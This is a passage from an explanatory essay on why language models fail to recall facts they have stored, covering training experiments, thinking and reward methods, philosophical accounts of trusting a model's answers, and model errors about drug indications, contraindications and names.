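Rare facts are hard to recall even in reply to direct questions, which direction does not explain. In an earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed that recall also depends on how many forms of a fact a model has seen. They invented 100,000 people, among them Anya Briar Forger, who was born in Princeton on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. They trained a small model on these biographies alone, going through them 540 times, until it could reproduce them almost perfectly.

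Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it would learn how to answer questions, and tested it on the other half. It answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. A larger model that went through the biographies 1,350 times did no better, so the problem was not a lack of repetition. Varying the text, however, had a large effect:

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers |
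|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, they trained classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal activity as it processed a biography. In the model that had seen only one biography per person, the classifiers could almost never detect the employer (about 2%) until just before the text named it. The model had tied "Meta" to all the preceding details together rather than to Anya herself, and a question that contains only her name does not supply those details. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could detect all six facts as soon as her name had appeared. When the order of the details changes between biographies, her name is the only thing that reliably comes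 before the employer, so the model learns to rely on it.

The first model's one exception was birth dates, where it answered 33% of questions. This fits the account because the birth date always came straight after the name.

This experiment shows, under controlled conditions, what Calderon and colleagues call a fact that a model encodes but does not recall. It also helps explain why they found no average difference between formal and conversational questions on their WikiProfile test. Varied training text ties a fact to the name of the person or thing it describes, and both versions of the question contain that name.

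Training on reversed text has the same weakness. Golovneva and colleagues applied reverse training to biographies like these and asked the model for the person's name. It gave the full name 99% of the time when the question contained all six details, but 0% of the time when the question contained only the birth date. In reversed text the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to produce it from all of them together. A user who has only one detail may therefore not get the right name from a model that would give it if the question included all six.

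Training on many paraphrases of a fact does not teach a model to recall it in reverse if they all present it in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, models trained on 30 such paraphrases of each fact about an invented celebrity still failed the reverse questions.

### Rare facts and rewritten text

Recall of rare facts probably suffers from a lack of variety in the training text, because few people write about them. Nobody appears to have confirmed this for a frontier model. Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by page views, which reflect readers' interest rather than the number of different texts in which a fact appears. Frequency and variety are also correlated on the web, so separating their effects requires an experiment with invented data.

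A model can learn to recall a fact that appears in just one form if its training data also describes similar subjects in several ways. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the text about those people had not changed. The model had apparently learned from the people with several biographies to tie facts to names, and applied this to everyone. Adding ordinary encyclopedia articles and books instead did not have this effect, so the added text has to be similar. By analogy, training on thousands of well-described medicines might help a model recall facts about an obscure one, provided that the texts about them are alike.

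Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important text in several ways before pre-training. A small language model can do this, since the task does not require knowledge of the facts, and even shuffling sentences or translating them into French helps. Mixing questions and answers into the training text from the start gave 86.6% accuracy even with one biography per person, compared with 9.7% when they were added afterwards. Fine-tuning often fails to correct a model that has already tied a fact to the wrong cue.

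Rewriting is riskier for medical text than for invented biographies. A paraphrase that drops "not" from a warning, or changes "per day" to "per dose", would teach the model a dangerous error in several forms.

### What thinking adds

Training determines which cues lead a model to a fact, but the model can supply some of the missing cues by thinking. In WikiProfile, thinking recovered many facts that models had failed to recall. The usual explanation for why thinking helps, that it breaks a hard problem into steps, doesn't seem to apply to a question such as who was the tenth king of Nepal.

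In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for another explanation. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on and off. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 simple, template-based questions from EntityQuestions. For each question, they sampled 100 answers and estimated *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct.

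Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often most clearly at high *k*. On SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score at some values of *k*. So thinking produces correct answers that hardly ever appear without it, even over many attempts, rather than just making likely answers slightly likelier. Multi-step questions showed no sign of benefiting more than simple ones, but only about a tenth of the questions were multi-step.

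**More computation.** A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces, so it can do more computation by writing more tokens before the answer. Later tokens can then use the results. To test whether this helps by itself, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original text. With this filler, accuracy on the first answer rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

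The researchers also tried thinking mode with a single "Let me think." to test whether the mode itself improves the model's answers, whatever text it contains. The model did consistently worse with this than with the long filler. For example, when asked in which year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, it answered 2019 without thinking. It gave the correct year, 2018, with its own thinking, which only restated the question and planned a web search it could not carry out. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

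**Related facts.** Filler never matched real thinking over the full range of *k*, so the content of the thinking matters too. The thinking text seldom contained logical steps but often listed facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts and removed any that repeated the question or revealed either the correct answer or the model's final answer. They gave the remaining list to the model in place of its thinking, or as part of the prompt with thinking switched off. In both cases the facts helped considerably more than filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with the list worked as well as full thinking and took far less computation.

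For example, when the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, it answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered "Birendra". It also answered correctly when the researchers gave it only the facts about the first nine kings. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

Psychologists describe a similar effect in people, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to remember. But a list of nine kings also makes the tenth easier to guess, just as the first letter of a city's name helps someone guess the city. Removing statements that contain the answer does not remove these hints. Some of the benefit may come from inference rather than recall, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

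Whether computation or related facts matter more also depends on how many times one asks. In another experiment from the same study, Gemini with ordinary thinking answered correctly in 27.9% of attempts on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only slightly more often than with filler. For someone who asks once, most of the gain apparently comes from the additional computation, while related facts seem to matter more for finding a correct answer among many samples.

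### Why longer thinking is not always better

Gekhman and colleagues varied the length of the filler and summarised the gain in a single number weighted towards high values of *k*. On SimpleQA Verified, the gain grew up to about 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The experiment does not establish why, but one plausible reason is that thousands of repetitions of "Let me think." look nothing like the text on which the model learned to think.

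Thinking has another weakness, because any fact the model recalls along the way may be false. If each fact had an independent 95% chance of being correct, a chain of five would be free of errors 77% of the time, but a chain of 20 only 36% of the time. A false fact can cue a wrong answer, just as a true one can cue the right answer.

To measure this, Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each thinking text.

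| Thinking text | Correct answers on SimpleQA Verified | Correct answers on EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All facts correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

These gaps exaggerate the harm from false facts, since hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore also compared texts with and without false facts for the same question. They plotted the two success rates against each other and fitted lines, which would have a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

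This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the success rates are based on as few as ten thinking texts, and random error in the rate on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect. False facts during thinking probably do some harm, but it is uncertain how much. They are still a warning sign, because answers that follow them are wrong more often.

Choosing the better thinking texts improves accuracy somewhat. In a simulation on SimpleQA Verified, keeping only texts that recalled some facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. However, the simulation relied on web search to check the facts, and anyone who can search for those can usually search for the answer too. The method makes more sense in training, where a developer could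 reward a model for recalling correct facts while it works towards an answer.

### Rewarding models for successful recall

Developers usually train models to think by rewarding correct answers to math and programming problems, which does not necessarily teach them to recall facts well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first tested whether models already think as well as they can about factual questions. They added "think step-by-step" to the questions for four models that think without being told to. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. These gains are small, but the reminder should not help at all if a model is already thinking as well as it can.

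Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with rewards for factual answers. The model answered each TriviaQA question eight times, thinking before each answer. The reward for an answer was

*r = r_answer + 0.1 × (f − 1)*.

Here *r_answer* is 1 if the answer matches the correct one exactly, 0.5 if it only contains it and 0 otherwise. The value of *f* is 1 if the answer is in the required format and 0 if it is not, which lowers the reward by 0.1. The reward does not score the thinking itself. The training software subtracted the average reward of the eight attempts from each attempt's reward. It then made the attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

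| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA (difficult factual questions) | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps) | 71.5% | 74.5% |

For the first four tests, another model extracts the answer, and these figures count it as correct if it contains the right name or phrase. Stricter scoring shows a far larger gain on TriviaQA, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that gain must come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

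The gains on the other four tests suggest that the model learned something more general than the answers to its training questions. But the largest gain came on the kind of question it had practised. The training helped least on SimpleQA, where the model's recall was poorest, and the gain there was too small to distinguish from chance.

It is unclear what the model learned to do. Its thinking became only slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in its content. Often the model just reached the correct answer sooner. Training it instead to imitate its own successful thinking raised TriviaQA accuracy only to 63.8%, so rewards added something that imitation did not. Yang and colleagues rewarded direct answers without any written thinking, and their models still recovered some facts that they had missed in 128 attempts. Recall can apparently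 improve without any visible improvement in thinking.

### What has worked in frontier models

Few of these remedies have evidence from models that were among the best available when researchers tested them.

| Remedy | Most capable models in which researchers have shown a benefit |
|---|---|
| Thinking before the answer | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| An added instruction to think step by step | GPT-5.2 |
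| Filler text or a list of related facts in place of thinking | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Rewards for correct recall | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Reverse training | A model with 7 billion weights for invented facts, and one with 1.4 billion for real facts |
| Two-way training with hidden words | Gemma 3 4B |
| Sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" | A model with 1 billion weights |
| Varied biographies | Models with 124 and 302 million weights |

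Thinking is the only method that has produced large gains in frontier models, and it does not recover every fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, cheaper model and not Google's strongest at the time, but the same mechanisms very likely operate in larger models.

The training remedies are harder to judge. An experiment with invented people can show that a cause is real, but not how much it contributes to the errors of a model trained on trillions of words of text, much of which repeats the same facts in different ways. Developers of frontier models may already rewrite or reverse some of their training text, but outsiders cannot check because the training data is not public. Users can often turn thinking on, but they cannot find out whether a particular drug warning appeared in the training data in one form or in twenty.

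## What it takes to trust a source of facts

Users cannot inspect a model's training data, so they must judge the model by its answers and by what others report about them. The figure they are most likely to see is the model's accuracy on a test. Whether a high score is a good reason to believe the next answer depends on which questions the model gets wrong and whether anyone can spot the errors.

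### What an accuracy score leaves out

Average accuracy is the share of questions in a fixed set that a source answers correctly. Consistency means giving the same answer to questions with the same meaning. Reliability means being right across the range of ways people actually ask. A source signals its limits if it shows which of its answers are doubtful, for instance by expressing low confidence or declining to answer.

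Other writers draw these distinctions differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "consistency" for behaviour across repeated runs under identical conditions, "robustness" for performance when conditions change, and "predictability" for recognising likely failure. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats paraphrasing a question as a change in conditions and notes that average accuracy does not measure these properties.

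Suppose a model answers 95% of direct questions and 70% of reverse questions correctly. It would score 95% on a test of direct questions, but users who ask half their questions in reverse would get correct answers only 82.5% of the time. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as when a model gives the same incorrect dose however the question is phrased.

### The handbook and the witness

Imagine two sources of information about 1,000 medicines. One is a handbook with 900 correct entries and 100 blank pages. The other is a person who always answers, but whose answers depend on how the question is phrased. Each phrasing has a one-in-ten chance of producing a wrong answer, which sounds just like a right one. If you ask each source once about every medicine, both give about 900 right answers.

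Both therefore give the right answer for 90% of the medicines. But the handbook's answers are all right, while one in ten of the witness's is wrong. A reader who wants to be sure about all 1,000 medicines only has to look up the 100 that the handbook leaves out. If she asks the witness instead, she has to look up all 1,000, which makes the witness almost useless to her.

The handbook's errors, unlike the witness's, are visible and stay in the same place. A third source, a handbook with 100 misprinted entries that look like all the others, helps to separate these two properties.

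| Source | Right | Wrong | Blank | Can rephrasing change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook with gaps | 900 | 0 | 100 | No |
| Misprinted handbook | 900 | 100 | 0 | No |
| Witness | About 900 | About 100 | 0 | Yes |

For someone who looks up a single medicine, the misprinted handbook is as risky as the witness. She is safer with the first handbook because she can see its gaps. Whether errors stay the same matters more to the people who test and correct a source. A reviewer who checks every entry in the misprinted handbook once can publish a list of 100 corrections that helps all readers. Questioning the witness once about every medicine also turns up about 100 errors, but a list of them is of little use to people who phrase their questions differently.

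The witness has one advantage over the misprinted handbook, because rephrasing a question can expose an error. If each phrasing got a correct answer 90% of the time and failed independently, the majority of three answers would be right 97.2% of the time. However, one person's phrasings tend to have a lot in common, and taking the majority doesn't remove errors that share a cause. For example, a patient who starts from a rash will ask about the rash each time.

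How much a one-in-ten risk matters depends on the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a right answer, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the answer is right. Acting on it without checking is better than not acting if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, if

*p > L / (B + L)*.

If the possible loss equals the benefit, an answer only has to be more likely right than wrong. If the loss is 50 times the benefit, *p* has to exceed 98%. The entries in the handbook with gaps meet that standard, but the witness's answers do not.

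### Relying on a source and trusting it

Most philosophers regard trust as more than reliance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. People rely on something when they plan on it happening, perhaps with some doubts. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed if it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed them. The philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust can be betrayed, because it depends on the other person's goodwill as well as their competence.

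Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that this kind of trust makes no sense for a chatbot, which does not have beliefs in the usual sense and so cannot be sincere about them. A more modest question is whether people can believe a chatbot's answers without confirming them elsewhere, as most people do when an online shop lists a product as out of stock. Trusting a model in this sense just means relying on what it says.

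Philosophers have long debated when a hearer may believe a speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists say a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable. Global reductionists accept reasons to think testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists want reasons that apply to this speaker on this occasion. Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have reason to doubt it.

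A model's published accuracy is a global reason to trust it, and a familiar objection to such reasons is that the reliability of testimony varies by subject. Friends are usually right about their own taste in music and less often about politics. Similarly, models recall common facts better than rare ones. Someone who asks about a rare medicine needs a reason to believe that particular answer, and the model's average accuracy on thousands of other questions is a poor substitute.

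Non-reductionism seems more lenient. An error rate of 10% does not make any given answer unlikely to be true, so it may not count as grounds for doubt. But one traditional defence, which goes back to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, is that people are disposed to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to believe a speaker. It is not obvious that either point applies when the speaker is a computer program.

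Magnus lists five ways people ordinarily judge a claim: the authority of the source, an expert style, the plausibility of the content, spot checks on what they already know, and comparison with other sources. Spot checks work on an ordinary source because its expertise is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. ChatGPT, however, could explain a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science well and then misdescribe a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers mention. The example dates from 2023. Magnus also makes the more contestable claim that chatbots have no model of anything except discourse, but the point about spot checks doesn't depend on it. If a model recalls common facts better than rare ones, it will tend to do better on what the user already knows than on what she needs to ask.

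### Answers that could easily have been wrong

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The generality problem is the difficulty of saying which process that is. A language model might correctly answer 90% of all questions, 99% of direct questions about common medicines, and 60% of questions about which rare medicine causes a given symptom. If a patient asks it a question of the last kind, the process behind her belief is 90% reliable when described as asking a language model, but 60% reliable when described as asking it that kind of question.

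Another approach is the "safety" condition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* attributes mainly to Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa. It holds that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. Bertrand Russell's stopped clock shows why this seems right. Someone who looks at noon at a clock that stopped at twelve has a true belief about the time and good reasons for it, but would have been wrong a few minutes earlier or later. Pritchard requires a belief formed in the same way to be true in most nearby possible situations and in all the very close ones, while Williamson allows no errors in any nearby situation.

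Suppose a patient asks the witness for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller and gets the right number. She could easily have asked whether eight tablets are too many instead, and got a wrong answer. Her belief is true in the same way as the belief about noon. The handbook with gaps does better because a blank page leaves the reader with no belief rather than a false one, and situations in which a person forms no belief do not count against safety. Similarly, a pedestrian who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, even if she could easily have been looking at a squirrel instead.

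Sosa's and Williamson's accounts of safety can differ on whether a reader's true beliefs from the misprinted handbook are safe. Sosa's version considers only the belief in question, so a belief based on a correct entry is safe, because the entry would have been the same whenever the reader looked. Some of Williamson's formulations also count errors about other matters if they come from the same method. On those formulations, even the reader's true beliefs are unsafe, because she could easily have looked up one of the misprinted medicines.

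Williamson's view also supports a defence of the witness, because he distinguishes methods very finely. Someone who walks backwards from a pencil on a desk can see it clearly at first and is only guessing by the end, although she can't tell at which step her eyesight became unreliable. Williamson treats the close and distant views as different methods, so she knows about the pencil while she is near it. By the same reasoning, a phrasing that gets the right answer could be a different method from one that doesn't, and a patient who happened to use the right phrasing would know the dose. Even if she would, she could not tell that she had used the right one, so this knowledge would not help her decide whether to check.

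Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, draw on the philosopher Edward Craig's account of a good informant, who is competent and gives others a recognisable sign of it. They argue that a system has to make its limits visible when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and that a general disclaimer is not enough. Accuracy is a separate matter, since a system can overstate its certainty about a correct answer or flag an invented one as unverified.

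*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) turns the idea behind the safety condition into a test for models that recommend one of two options. The test is to repeat the request, reword it without changing the decision, make the situation more specific, and then broaden it. The longer the recommendation stays the same through these steps, the more "warrant" it has, and one that changes on repetition or rewording has none. In all seven models, recommendations with more warrant tended to be those on which people independently agreed, and the link was statistically significant in six. A model's stated confidence did not capture the same information.

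Only repetition and rewording carry over cleanly to facts, because a change in context can change the correct answer. For example, the right dose may be different for a patient with kidney disease. The method also measures stability, not accuracy, so a source that consistently gave the same wrong answer would get a perfect score.

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked whether a language model can know anything. They adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and illustrated some of them with the claim that platypuses are mammals. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, accepted the claim but also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. It therefore failed a definition that requires a true belief to fit with the model's other beliefs. It met two others: one requires a justification, which the model gave by explaining step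 by step why platypuses are mammals, and the other requires the belief to lead mostly to correct predictions. In their survey of 105 people, 54% of the philosophers thought models did not know anything at the time and 11% thought they did, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists.

This disagreement matters less to users than it might seem, because people regularly gain knowledge from handbooks, which have no knowledge themselves under any of these definitions.

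### The argument against relying on models

The case against relying on language models for high-stakes facts has five premises and two conclusions:

1. Models fail under some cues to give facts that they give under others.
2. High-stakes questions often carry cues under which models fail.
3. The failure is hard to notice.
4. Published accuracy does not show how often the failure happens in use.

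*Therefore, people should not rely on unaided answers for high-stakes facts.*

5. Available safeguards do not make up for this.

*Therefore, people should not rely on aided answers for high-stakes facts either.*

Relying on an answer here means believing it and acting on it without independent confirmation. An unaided answer comes from the model's weights alone, while an aided one also uses a safeguard, such as retrieval, abstention or a human check. The argument does not rule out other uses, such as asking a model which drug interactions might be a problem and then reading the package leaflet.

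The WikiProfile results support premise 1 well. Premise 1 would matter little in practice if questions about medicines and poisons seldom carried the troublesome cues, so the argument also needs premise 2. If premise 3 were false, a model would resemble the handbook with gaps, and users could look up whatever was missing. If premise 4 were false, users would at least know the odds and could compare them with the stakes.

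The first conclusion also depends on the unstated principle that nobody should rely on a source for a high-stakes fact if the source could easily be wrong without any sign and its error rate is unknown. The safety condition supports this principle. The formula for when to act also supports it, without appealing to the concept of knowledge, because someone who does not know *p* cannot tell whether it is above the threshold.

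Premise 5 is the most vulnerable because it covers every available safeguard, so a single safeguard that works well enough would refute it. Even then, the conclusion about unaided answers would hold.

### Are people any better?

Human recall also depends on cues, so one could object that the argument would rule out relying on people as well. A name on the tip of the tongue may come back only after some effort, and Calderon and colleagues compare this state to what thinking does for a model. Effort helps in both cases, but a person in this state notices that something is missing and can say so. In WikiProfile, by contrast, fewer than 5% of the models' answers were partial, evasive or otherwise impossible to grade. The instructions asked for a bare answer, which may have discouraged the models from admitting ignorance.

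People also misremember things without noticing, so the difference is one of degree. More importantly, experts do not have to rely on memory for high-stakes facts. A pharmacist who is unsure of a dose, for example, can look it up.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, explains why looking things up matters even when the resulting sentence is the same. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is well supported if it comes from a calibrated instrument, whose logs and standards would reveal an error, but poorly supported if a model writes it because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. A model inherits corrections that people made before its training ended, but its weights cannot reflect a warning issued last week. A pharmacist who checks a current database can find that warning, and so can a model that uses retrieval, so the argument applies only to answers given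 without retrieval.

Another reply is that experts disagree with one another more than models do. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with 137 primary-care physicians surveyed in 2017. For two imaginary patients, each in a long and a short visit, the physicians had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to discuss services such as cancer screening or help with quitting smoking. Each model answered the same survey in the role of 137 simulated physicians. The real physicians' ratings varied more than the models' in all four scenarios, with median standard deviations of 0.77 to 1.39, compared with 0.40 to 0.55 for the models. Giving the models the instructions in three different formats made little difference.

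The study is about priorities, on which competent doctors may reasonably differ, rather than facts with one right answer. It also compares 137 different people with one program playing 137 roles, so the program would be expected to vary less. The models' more uniform choices were not always better. Several models chose services with a greater expected gain in life-years than the physicians did, but as a group they neglected advice on diet, exercise and weight. In the short visits, 38% of the physicians gave such advice a high priority, compared with 8.8% of the simulated ones. A second doctor who disagrees with the first can reveal a mistake, but asking the same model again is much less likely to reveal one that it makes every time.

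The most serious reply is that a language model should be compared with whatever the user would otherwise rely on, not with an ideal pharmacist. For someone with a question at two in the morning, the alternative may be asking a friend, searching the web or guessing, and a source that is right nine times in ten may well be an improvement.

Experts, where available, have three advantages over an unaided model. They can look things up, they know some of their own gaps, and they are accountable. A patient can ask a pharmacist to explain an answer, and a regulator can discipline a careless pharmacist, so pharmacists have reason to check before they speak. Karnatak and colleagues likewise argue that users need to be able to question and contest what a system tells them.

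These advantages don't help people with no such access, so the argument is weaker for them. It is a reason to prefer a pharmacist, a poison helpline or a package leaflet when they can reach one, but not to prefer a guess to a model. Finding out whether people decide better with a model than with their usual sources requires trials with members of the public as well as tests of the model alone.

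## Errors on health and safety questions: missing, unrecalled, misread or withheld facts

Premise 2 of the argument against relying on models is that high-stakes questions often contain cues under which models fail. Models do make mistakes on medical and safety questions, but failed recall is only one of several possible causes. The cause matters because a remedy for one kind of error may not fix another.

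| Cause | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The model never stored the fact | A document that contains the fact |
| Unrecalled | The model stored the fact, but the question does not bring it out | Other wording, more cues or thinking |
| Misread | The model misunderstands the user's account of the case | A clearer account |
| Withheld | The model leaves out a fact that it gives to other users | A direct question, or an instruction to include the fact |
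| Abandoned | The model gives up a right answer after hearing a wrong one | Asking before mentioning anyone else's opinion |

### Missing: what drug articles leave out

An indication is a condition that a drug treats, and a contraindication is a condition that makes the drug dangerous to take. For example, type 2 diabetes is an indication for metformin, and the muscle disease myasthenia gravis is a contraindication for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which can worsen the patient's weakness. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) investigated whether the texts that models learn from cover indications and contraindications equally well. For each of 574 drugs, they drew three indications and three contraindications from PrimeKG, a database of medical facts. They searched for the names of these conditions in the drug's Wikipedia article, up to 40 abstracts from the research index PubMed, and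 the official labels that manufacturers write for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Text | Indications named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% |
| FDA labels (472 of the drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% |

Each drug contributes equally to both columns, so the longer articles on famous drugs cannot explain the difference. The search method cannot explain it either, since half of the PubMed search was for adverse effects and contraindications. The labels mention both kinds of fact about equally often, although the "Contraindications" section contains only 2.6% of the contraindications. Most of those that the labels do mention appear in other sections, such as the general warnings.

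Rayeed and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models, with five-option questions on 600 facts of each kind. Between the smallest model tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the largest, with 14 billion, accuracy on indications rose by 18.3 percentage points to 49.8%. Accuracy on contraindications rose by only 5.0 points to 27.2%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

These results are compatible with the strongest models storing nearly all WikiProfile facts, because WikiProfile only covers facts stated in the openings of Wikipedia articles. A model could store every sentence in Wikipedia and still lack the nine in ten contraindications that the drug articles omit. The Qwen models are also small, and Gemma 3 12B, which is similar in size, had stored only 64% of the WikiProfile facts.

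Gaps in the text do not fully explain these errors, however. On facts that Wikipedia does name, the largest Qwen model chose the right indication 84.2% of the time but the right contraindication only 40.0% of the time. The second figure comes from 40 questions, but the difference is large. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles begin with a drug's uses and put its warnings in long lists. If so, the model may have stored some contraindications weakly or have trouble recalling them, rather than lacking them entirely. The study did not test encoding, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

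The low percentages in the table also exaggerate how much the texts leave out. PrimeKG often lists a narrow subtype, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, where a text mentions only the broader disease. This mismatch affects the labels too, so comparing the texts is more informative than any single percentage.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results on these questions for frontier models. They would very likely score much higher, since they learn from far more text, probably including public drug labels. They may still be less accurate on the contraindications of obscure drugs. In Wikipedia, the gap between the two kinds of fact was 13.9 points for drugs with few entries in PrimeKG and 1.6 points for those with many.

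Supplying missing facts can reduce errors. When Rayeed and colleagues gave three models with 7–8 billion parameters a passage that named the condition, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications, so the models could evidently use safety information when they had it. Replacing Wikipedia and PubMed passages with passages from FDA labels raised accuracy on contraindications from 40.0% to 55.8% for the 135 questions where the label stated the answer, but lowered it from 17.1% to 12.2% for the other 211. This works out to a rise from about 26% to 29% over all 346 questions. The overall gain is the more realistic one, because users don't know in advance whether the label states the answer.

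### Drug names as cues

A patient may know a drug only by its brand name, such as Zyban, while the medical literature mostly uses the generic name, bupropion. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gallifant and colleagues, which found that this mismatch could confuse the models of the time. If a model answers a question about bupropion correctly but gets the same question about Zyban wrong, it has stored the answer but failed to recall it under the brand name. It may not have stored the fact that Zyban is bupropion, or it may have stored that fact and failed to use it. Giving both names in the question should help in either case.

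A drug's name can also lead a model to an answer that it never learned. The World Health Organization standardises the endings of many generic names. For example, "-cillin" marks a type of antibiotic. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, invented drugs with real endings, such as "dimicillin", and asked ten models what they were. The options were the definition that the ending implies, definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The models favoured the implied definition much more for these names than for pure nonsense such as "dimiglimto", and the effect was stronger in larger models. When asked open questions, models also made up medical details. Of the 70 answers Mo and colleagues examined that treated an invented drug as real, about 55 contained claims that belonged to real drugs. Telling the models to think step by step made them more cautious, but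 also slightly worse at recognising real drugs.

To find out whether models treat real drugs in the same way, Mo and colleagues altered the names of 653 of them. They measured the probability *p* that a model gave to the right definition when it saw the full name, the real ending on an invented stem, the real stem with an invented ending, or an entirely invented name. The contribution of the ending is

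*ending score = (p_ending − p_invented) / (p_full − p_invented)*.

Suppose a model gives the right definition of ampicillin a probability of 0.9. Replacing the name with "dimicillin" lowers the probability to 0.8, and replacing it with "dimiglimto" lowers it to 0.2. The ending score is then (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.86, so nearly all of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin comes from the ending "-cillin".

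The table shows what mainly determined the answers of three models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Model | The whole name | The ending | No reliable difference from an invented name | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 115 drugs | 120 drugs | 384 drugs | 34 drugs |
| Qwen2.5 | 157 | 206 | 250 | 40 |
| Meditron 3 (Qwen2.5 with medical training) | 152 | 204 | 242 | 55 |

An answer based on the ending of a drug's name is a guess, even if it is correct, and resembles the WikiProfile category "inferred without encoding". Such guesses work well when the question only concerns the type of drug. OLMo chose the right definition about as often for drugs it identified by their endings as for those it identified by their whole names. Guessing is riskier when drugs with the same ending differ. For example, when asked an open question, OLMo described antazoline as working like naphazoline. It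 also tended to rely more on endings for drugs that were rarer in its training text, though the correlation was weak. The models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the ending, so they were no warning that an answer was a guess.

Names were even more misleading in Li and colleagues' tests on traditional Chinese medicines. New Snow Tablets contain no snow, and Saiga Horn Capsules have ten ingredients, but one model listed only saiga horn. When the models lacked information about a medicine's ingredients, they listed common herbs. The model that listed only saiga horn also listed licorice in 153 of 220 medicines, although only 55 contain it. The models were small, except for GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Their answers look far more like guesses about missing facts than failed recall.

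Li and colleagues then showed models a list of ingredients for each medicine and asked whether it was correct. Half of the lists were wrong. Llama3-Chinese-8B accepted every list, so it scored 50%. It scored 82% when its prompt included relevant entries from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia, but it still accepted 39 of the 110 wrong lists.

### Misread: the same case in a patient's words

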